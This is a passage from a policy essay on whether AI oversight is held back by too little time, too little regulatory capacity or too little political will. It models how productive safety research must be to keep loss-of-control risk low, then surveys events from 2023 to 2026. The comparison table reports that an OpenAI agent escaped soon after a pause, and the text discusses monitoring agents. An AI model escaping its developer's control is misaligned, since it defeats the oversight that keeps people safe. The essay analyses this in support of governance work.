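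Gan studied how productive that research has to be. In his scenario, a developer takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A regulator promises to keep the risk of losing control of AI below roughly 1% a month. It also promises to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up.

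Without better safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety and the research is as productive as Gan's main assumption, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2. The regulator has 30 months, the normal 18 plus 12 of delay, so it can keep its promises on both risk and delay only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. At half the assumed productivity, the job would take over 34 months, and the regulator would have to accept more risk or more delay.

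The best plan he describes is to do safety research first and then follow the normal course of development. In this scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can make the same progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which a version of this plan works, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years.

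These percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan acknowledged that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. His model also assumes that methods which work on one system will keep protecting people from later, stronger ones. If those methods stop working, extra time before the last few generations of AI would be worth much more than extra time now.

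Technical safety does not remove the need for institutional capacity. A developer could find a reliable but expensive way to control its systems and then not use it, to stay ahead of competitors. Someone must also be able to tell whether a claimed solution works, preferably someone other than the company selling the system.

### What the record from 2023 to 2026 supports

The three tests from growth diagnostics give different answers for AI.

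How much people value relief from a constraint is easiest to see for expertise. Frontier developers offer pay packages worth millions to the kind of people public testing bodies need. Official salaries don't reflect this shortage, just as a fixed electricity price doesn't reflect a shortage of power, so it appears instead as slow hiring in Brussels. Time has no comparable price. Companies spend billions on computing power to go faster, which shows how much a delay would cost them but not how much it would be worth to everyone else. This test therefore detects a shortage of capacity more easily than a shortage of time, even if time matters more.

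The best evidence that outcomes change with the constraint is still the American savings banks, which took more risk after they lost their supervisors. AI offers one suggestive case. After OpenAI began monitoring its agents more closely, it reported a later Australian hack much faster than the Medicare break-in, though AI had not slowed down in general. But this was an improvement in the company's own capacity, not a public body's. As for time, OpenAI's two-week pause in August was too short to show what a year-long pause would do.

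Workarounds are common in the United States, and many bypass the federal government. California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws because Congress had not acted, which mainly reflects a lack of federal political will. The use of private testers suggests a shortage of public capacity. Donors pay METR to do work that a government could fund, and Illinois requires developers to hire private auditors, which saves the state from hiring its own evaluators.

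Most comparisons between governments are confounded, because something else changed along with capacity or time:

| Comparison | What it seems to show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The British institute has achieved more than the American centre | Money and staff improve oversight | Both main British parties supported the institute, while the White House removed a director of the centre and told it to stop publishing |
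| The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI | Slow institutions need more time | Dozens of company heads had asked for a delay |
| California rejected SB 1047 and accepted SB 53 | States can manage disclosure but not stricter control | Most large developers opposed SB 1047, and the governor had his own objections |
| An OpenAI agent escaped soon after a pause | Extra time does little good | OpenAI chose how long to pause and what to do meanwhile |
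| OpenAI reported a later hack much faster | Better monitoring works | A public scandal had made delay embarrassing |

The EU comes closest to a case where capacity alone was scarce. The AI Office used its new powers promptly, so there was some will to act, but it had only a few dozen people to supervise the most powerful models. European oversight would probably improve more with extra evaluators than with a few extra months, at least for accidents and misuse.

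In Washington, political will looks scarcer than either capacity or time. Raising the testing centre's budget to Watney's $84 million would cost $74 million a year. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $4.2 billion a month on computing power in 2026. If a month's delay wasted even a tenth of that, it would cost OpenAI $420 million, enough to fund the increase for more than five years. Capacity would therefore cost far less than delay, yet the government still has not funded it. The government might also waste part of a larger budget if officials kept suppressing the centre's findings.

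Time is more likely to be the binding constraint for loss of control than for any other danger. More inspectors can get companies to use existing safety methods, but they cannot make those methods good enough for superhuman systems. If reliable methods are many years away, even a very good regulator could do little more than confirm that the systems are unsafe, and it would then need the authority and political support to keep them switched off.
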